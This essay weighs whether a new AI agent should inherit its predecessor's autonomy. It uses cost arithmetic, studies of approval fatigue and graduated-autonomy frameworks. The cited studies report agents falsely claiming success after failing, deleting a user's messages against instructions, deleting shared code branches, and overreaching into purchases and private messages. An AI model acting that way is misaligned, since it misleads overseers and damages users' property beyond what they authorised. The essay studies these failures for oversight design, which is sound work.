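Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, cite earlier research as showing that users often keep trusting a system after an update makes it worse. Other experiments partly support this. *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020) found no significant effect of a change in accuracy on trust, though it could have missed a small one. Wang and Yin (2023), in *Watch Out for Updates*, changed an AI's explanations but not its advice. People noticed, but how often they followed the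 advice did not reliably change. This was reasonable because the advice was as good as before.

*How does variation in AI performance affect trust in AI-infused systems* (2024) reports a contrary result. Its 27 participants used a simulated voice assistant for a car, whose accuracy could be 50%, 70% or 90% after each announced upgrade. Their trust followed the accuracy of the current version. But they could easily tell when the assistant had made a mistake. Unwarranted trust probably lasts longest where mistakes are hard to see, as with a wrong date in an email, which may go unnoticed for weeks.

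Showing people what has changed in an agent can help them judge the new version. In the experiment by Solomon and colleagues, 280 people corrected an agent's moves in a simple grid game. After each of five rounds, the software chose a new version that fitted their corrections but was sometimes worse overall. One group saw the old and new versions play side by side on the board they had just corrected. Another group saw them on a board where the two versions' scores differed most. When the new version was worse, the second group correctly preferred the old one 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for the first group. The first group could see whether their corrections had worked on the familiar board, but not what had gone wrong on others.

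An email product could do something similar by showing the user the old messages on which the two models' drafts differ most. It couldn't copy the method exactly, because the game scored every version, while the user would have to judge which draft was better.

### What an identifier can settle

According to an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, Anthropic recommends that every agent instance have its own cryptographic identifier. The identifier would stay the same for as long as the agent exists, appear in logs and be able to support revocation. A user with two email agents could then tell which one sent a message, keep a separate record for each, and shut one down while leaving the other running. If outsiders can also check the identifier, they can learn which organisation is responsible for the agent.

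Like an ERC-8004 identity, such an identifier doesn't show which model is running. The log would also have to include the versions of the model, instructions and tools used for each action, so the user could split the record at the date of a change.

Zhao and Zhao point out that copying an agent's files to a second server also copies its identifier. Their system therefore lets only one copy act as the original, and stops the old copy before starting the new one. This works if both copies follow the system's rules, but a stolen copy with working passwords can ignore them, so the services it uses would have to cut off its access. The user can't settle the matter by asking the agent either, because a new session may give the name of its software or server instead of its own.

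## What speaks for and against giving a new agent its predecessor's autonomy?

Whether the invoice agent should start with the email agent's freedom depends a good deal on what checking costs and what it prevents. Putting prices on these makes the arguments on both sides easier to judge.

### What a clean record costs

Suppose the user spends $1 worth of time reading each draft reminder, always spots a bad one, and loses $50 whenever a bad one reaches a customer. If a fraction p of the drafts are bad, letting the agent send reminders without review costs her an average of $50 × p per reminder. This is cheaper than reading each draft only if p is below 1/50, or 2%.

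She doesn't know p, but an agent with a 2% failure rate would produce n good drafts in a row with probability 0.98ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 149. So after about 150 drafts without a bad one, she can be 95% confident that the agent is good enough. She would need another 150 drafts for each additional action class, and would have to start over with each new agent. A company with 20 agents and five action classes each would have to read nearly 15,000 drafts, which takes about 250 hours at a minute per draft. If the invoice agent writes one reminder a week, 150 drafts would take almost three years, and the developer would probably have replaced the model several times by then.

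Many good agents would fail this test. An agent with a 1% failure rate, half the limit, would get through 149 drafts without a mistake only 22% of the time.

| What changes | Break-even failure rate | Clean drafts needed | Cost of reading them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2% | 149 | $149 |
| Reading a draft costs 25 cents | 0.5% | 598 | $150 |
| She can undo the action, so an error costs $5 | 20% | 14 | $14 |
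| An error costs $5,000 | 0.02% | about 15,000 | about $15,000 |

Showing that an agent can work without review costs roughly three times as much as one missed error, even if each review becomes cheaper. Skipping a cheaper review saves less, so the agent needs a lower error rate before skipping is worthwhile, and showing that takes more reviews. Whether errors can be reversed affects the total much more. If the user notices only 60% of bad drafts, reviewing is worth less to her and the break-even error rate rises to 3.3%, but she also sees fewer of the failures, so she still needs 149 drafts in which she notices nothing wrong.

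Each clean action she borrows from the email agent's record leaves her one fewer draft to read. If agents differ enough that even a spotless record counts as only 20 observations, she still has to read about 130 drafts. The borrowed record also has to be better than the standard she is applying to the new agent. The email agent's record of 98 good actions and 2 bad ones gives an error rate of 2%, which only equals the standard. If she starts from a Beta(1, 1) prior and gives that record a tenth of its weight, she needs about 157 clean drafts, slightly more than with no record at all. At full weight, she needs about 210.

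The 95% is also a choice. A user who only wants the lowest expected cost, and who starts from Beta(1, 1), can stop reading after 49 clean drafts, because her estimate of the failure rate then drops below 2%. If she had good reason to expect a 1% failure rate from the start, she could let the agent send on its first day. Her beliefs about similar agents can therefore matter more than how many drafts she reads.

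All this assumes that errors stay separate, and they may not. An invoice agent that records a wrong total may base next month's reminder on it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes a formula for this. If reviewing an action costs c and an unreviewed one does harm h on average, with h below c, the best share of actions to leave unreviewed is

(c − h) / (2βh),

up to a maximum of 1, where β describes how strongly unreviewed errors feed one another. With a $1 review, 30 cents of harm and β at 1.5, the best share is 78%. The user should then read about a fifth of the drafts, although reading one costs over three times the harm it would prevent on average. If β is zero, she should read none. Nobody has measured β for an agent like hers, but the formula gives a reason to keep reading a sample after an agent has earned its freedom.

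### The case for carrying autonomy over

A fresh start takes up reading time and also leaves work undone. *We Built the Most Secure AI Agent We Could* describes how a consultant gave a new agent a sales job with 13 steps, from first contact to a draft proposal. Under the consultant's rules, the agent could read the incoming enquiry and research the company, but not write a reply, create a client file or draft the proposal. Defenders of a fresh start can answer that these limits are temporary, and that $150 of reading is reasonable insurance against $50 errors that might otherwise recur for months. That answer works for types of action the agent performs every day, but not for those it performs once a week.

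A more serious worry is that people may not really do the extra checking. People who get too many requests stop reading them, so a fresh start might take up their time without adding safety. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts (its later figure was 97%). That could just mean that the agent usually asks for sensible things. But *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed software practitioners about permission requests, and a third of the 107 who answered said they had become less careful over time. About a fifth approved requests by default.

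People supervising an agent miss much of its overreach even in a short session. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action spent about eight seconds on each and blocked 59.6% of the overreach.

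Some users turn off approval prompts altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 of those the user had switched to approving everything automatically.

More checking could make an agent less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for the first 25 requests and then tires. When the agent asked about every action, 57% of dangerous actions got through, compared with 42% when it asked about 64% of its actions. The rate of tiring was assumed, so the simulation shows only that the effect is possible.

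However, fatigue makes the old record less reliable too. Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to assume that a user who repeatedly approves a decision wants it made automatically in future.

There are also ways to reduce prompts without assuming that two agents are alike. One is a sandbox, a closed-off environment in which an agent can do little damage. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reported that automatically approving sandboxed actions cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%. A sandbox is less useful for the invoice agent, whose job is to write to people outside it. Another option is to have software review each action. Anthropic's reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than its user authorised. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) objects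 that such a reviewer is often the only alternative to constant prompts that commercial agents offer, and that users may have little or no control over it.

Another argument for transfer is that it would help competition. If only the email agent can act freely, its user may stay with the same developer even when a rival is better, because she would have to spend months checking a new agent's work. The Data Transfer Initiative, which Riley directs, promotes moving personal data between services. Its *A turning point for AI portability* (2026) expresses the fear that AI companies will use people's own data to keep them from leaving, as earlier online services did.

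Users can already move some of this data. Claude can import and export memories, and most services let people download their chats, though the Initiative's *The shifting locus of AI portability* (2026) calls progress inconsistent and very incomplete. Google's Gemini can import memories and conversations from rival assistants, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *The New AI Chatbot Battleground*. But imported memories don't give a new agent permission to act or show the user how well it will work. If she could also export the old agent's drafts and her corrections, she could shorten a rival's trial by testing it on the same cases.

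Finally, the user may want to extend her trust to the new agent, and that is her decision. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 57% of respondents were more willing to grant permissions to a tool or vendor that they trusted from experience or reputation, so many people already carry some trust over. But other people share the risk. The buyer who waited outside Matt Robb's building had not agreed to Muse's settings, and an employee who gives an agent more autonomy is often risking an employer's money. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) proposes that an organisation should never let an agent operate above the level of accountability it is prepared to accept. That condition seems fair. It lets the user choose full transfer if she will answer for the result, but it doesn't justify software that transfers permissions without asking her.

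### The case for starting again

The user let the email agent send routine replies because she had read its drafts. If the product applies the same setting to a successor, it extends her permission to an agent she has never considered. This objection is about what she agreed to, so it doesn't depend on the weaker argument that trust is relational. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* includes a similar principle that an agent doesn't keep its authority after a relevant change merely because its identity is the same. Keeping that authority requires evidence that applies to the changed agent.

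But people can also give permission to whoever fills a role, as a landlord does with a cleaning company's staff and an administrator does in Microsoft Entra. Which kind the user gave depends on what she meant, and she may never have thought about it. The software can ask her once, when the agent changes. Until she answers, it is safer to assume that she gave permission only to the old agent, because a wrong guess may lose her a customer, while answering a needless question takes a few seconds.

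A new agent also fails on tasks its predecessor got right, and it is hard to tell which ones. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) tried to predict which questions small open-weight models would newly get wrong after an update. They used the new model's confidence and how differently the two versions responded, but no signal worked best for every task and update. The user therefore can't rely on one simple warning sign to decide which drafts to read.

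Two agents with similar accuracy can also need different amounts of supervision. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. People had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's to reach the same reliability.

The best reply is that old agents fail in new ways too. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) changed agents' tools without telling them. Agents with experience of the task copied their earlier commands instead of checking how the tool now worked, failed on most tasks, and then reported success. Agents new to the task mostly succeeded. Announcing the update barely helped. If a user's accounting software changes how it records a payment, an agent that has worked well for a year may be a worse choice than one installed that morning, though a new agent that has copied the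 old one's notes may have lost this advantage. The risk of new failures is therefore a reason to check an agent after any relevant change, including changes outside the agent itself.

Full transfer and a strict fresh start both seem to weaken developers' incentives to build reliable agents. A developer whose next model will inherit every permission has less reason to make sure that it is reliable before release. Friedman and Resnick found that newcomers must do worse than established players if cheating is to be unattractive, which also counts against transfer. But under a strict fresh start, a developer who has built an excellent email agent gets no credit for it when selling the next product. Developers would probably have the best reason to be careful if a good record shortened the next agent's trial and a bad release lengthened it. Nobody seems to have tested any of this on AI developers.

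A new agent can make a permanent mistake before it has any record. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her real inbox and didn't stop when she told it to. Anthropic's internal log of such incidents includes cases where agents deleted shared branches of code after misreading an instruction and tried to restructure a live database.

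This is a very good reason to start cautiously with irreversible actions, but a weak one against transfer in general. If an error costs $5,000, the user would need to see about 15,000 error-free actions before unsupervised work was worth the risk, and she will never see that many from any agent. She should keep approving such actions by the email agent too, so there is no autonomy to transfer for them. For actions she can undo, an early mistake does little more harm than a late one.

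Responsibility can also become unclear. If the invoice agent threatens the wrong customer under a permission that the user gave to the email agent, the user can argue that she never authorised it, and the developer can argue that she did. Making the new agent start without its predecessor's autonomy doesn't settle this by itself if software then expands its permissions automatically. A dated record of who gave which permission to which agent would settle it, and the user could write one just as easily under full transfer.

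### Rules that start every agent at the bottom

Published schemes for companies mostly favour making new agents earn autonomy from scratch. AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* puts every new agent on probation, however well it did in tests. *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026), from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body for computer security, treats a new agent as an "intern". *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) applies a similar idea to each skill separately.

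| | A new agent may | It gains autonomy when | It loses autonomy when |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Read and list, with two tools visible | Its score stays above a threshold for 50 actions | Its safety score falls too low, or software detects hidden instructions from an attacker |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Read and report | It has spent a minimum time at each level and passed five checks, including human sign-off | It causes a significant incident |
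| *The Digital Apprentice* | Observe | It has shown competence at that skill and a person authorises the promotion | Its quality at that skill falls |

All three make promotion slow and demotion quick. This makes sense when errors are much worse than extra reviews, since promoting an agent a month late adds some reading time, while demoting it a month late may lose several customers.

AWS scores each agent from 0 to 100 on its latest 50 actions. Accuracy makes up a quarter of the score, and safety, consistency, compliance and efficiency make up the rest. Safety also has its own minimum, so an agent can't compensate for dangerous behaviour by being quick. If human operators reject 30% of an agent's proposed actions, its safety score can't exceed 70.

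A probation of 50 actions is short. If the agent completes all 50 without a failure, the user can be 95% confident only that it fails less than about 6% of the time, which is three times the break-even rate for the $50 reminders. An agent on probation also only reads, so the user could learn that the invoice agent finds the right bills, but not that it writes a polite reminder. AWS reduces this risk by having a person approve high-risk actions at the next level, "supervised".

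When one agent delegates to another, AWS applies the lowest autonomy level in the chain. If a fully autonomous email agent starts a helper that is still on probation, the helper can only read. The rule also prevents a new agent from getting round its own limits by asking a trusted agent to act for it. This seems right even to someone who favours transferring trust, since a reliable agent can choose a careless helper.

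AWS is more lenient with a new version of an existing agent. A change to the agent's instructions, settings or tools triggers a set of tests. Some of these imitate attacks, and a single unauthorised action during an imitated attack blocks the release. AWS doesn't mention putting a version that passes back on probation, so the new version apparently keeps the old one's level of autonomy.

In the Cloud Security Alliance's framework, an agent needs at least 14 weeks to become a "principal", which works autonomously within its domain. It spends at least two weeks as an "intern", reading and reporting, four as a "junior", proposing actions for approval, and eight as a "senior", acting and notifying people afterwards. The technical and business owners approve every promotion, and the security team and a risk committee join them at the higher levels.

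A junior agent needs people to accept more than 95% of its recommendations. This threshold is too low for reminders where a failure costs $50, since a 5% failure rate would cost an average of $2.50 per reminder to save a $1 review. It is also easy to reach if reviewers are tired. Claude Code's users accept 93% to 97% of its requests, so an agent could come close to the threshold, or pass it, without anyone reading carefully. A user who adopted this rule should probably plant a few bad drafts to see whether she notices them.

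According to *AI agents don't earn trust. Their compliance infrastructure does* (2026), a software vendor's summary, this framework resets an agent's trust completely when its underlying model changes. If so, an agent whose developer replaces its model every three months would never reach the top level. *Recursive Governance* (2026) is stricter and proposes suspending an agent when its provider releases a new model version, then reinstating it only after a new validation.

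Probation can also last indefinitely if nobody has a reason to end it. GitLab advises companies to write down in advance what success rate, over how many cases, would justify more autonomy. Once an agent has met that standard, reviewers should ask at each regular review why its autonomy has not increased.

### Between a fresh start and full transfer

The user with the invoices has no security team or risk committee, and she may not want to wait 14 weeks. She can combine several milder rules.

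A *ceiling* limits what an agent may do, however good its record is. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* lets evidence raise or lower an agent's authority, but never above a ceiling set by the principal. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, which amounts to a ceiling. The invoice agent's user might decide that no agent may pay a bill or change a supplier's bank details without her approval. A new agent can inherit its predecessor's ceiling in full, because the ceiling doesn't depend on how reliable either agent is.

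A ceiling works only if it forbids some actions. Some of Yan's participants set their own rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and "never" for only 16. When the agent asked about actions beyond its task, they approved two thirds of them, and they blocked less overreach overall than people who reviewed each action individually.

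In a *shadow trial*, an agent proposes actions but does not carry them out. *The Agentic Company OS* (2026) makes this the lowest of four autonomy levels and assigns a level to each skill rather than to the whole agent. For a few weeks, the user could keep writing her own reminders while the invoice agent drafts the same ones, and compare them. A bad draft would then waste a minute of her time rather than lose her a customer. But she wouldn't learn how the agent handles an angry reply, because no customer receives its drafts.

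A *provisional level* gives the agent some autonomy until a fixed date, after which it has to ask again unless the user renews the permission. The expiry date limits what the user can lose. Suppose the invoice agent would send 40 reminders before the permission expires, and she thinks its failure rate is either 1% or 5%. By not reading the reminders, she saves $20 if the rate is 1% and loses $60 if it is 5%. The permission is worth giving if she thinks the 1% rate is more than three times as likely as the 5% rate.

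If she starts out thinking the two cases are equally likely, she needs 27 clean drafts in a shadow trial to reach those odds. If the email agent's record leads her to start out thinking the good case is twice as likely as the other, she needs only 10. Both numbers are far below 149 because she is risking 40 reminders instead of an unlimited number. The old record shortens the trial by 17 drafts, and the new agent still does nothing unsupervised on its first day.

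She can also carry over narrow permissions and drop broad ones. Anthropic does this when a Claude Code user switches from manual approval to automatic review. A rule that lets the agent run code formatters is kept, but one that lets it run any command is dropped. The invoice agent could inherit "acknowledge documents from existing customers" but not "deal with routine mail", which might not mean the same thing for bills as it did for correspondence.

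For the invoice agent, these rules could lead to a different start for each class of action:

- **Acknowledging bills:** full transfer. If a bad acknowledgement costs about $5 to put right, the agent would have to get more than one in five wrong before reading them all was worthwhile.
- **Reminders under $500 to existing customers:** a shadow trial of 10 to 30 drafts, then provisional permission for 40 reminders. She reads every fifth one, so that she doesn't depend on complaints to learn about mistakes.
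- **Larger reminders and new customers:** approval of each one until she has a record of those in particular.
- **Payments and changes to bank details:** approval every time, for the invoice agent and for any agent that replaces it.
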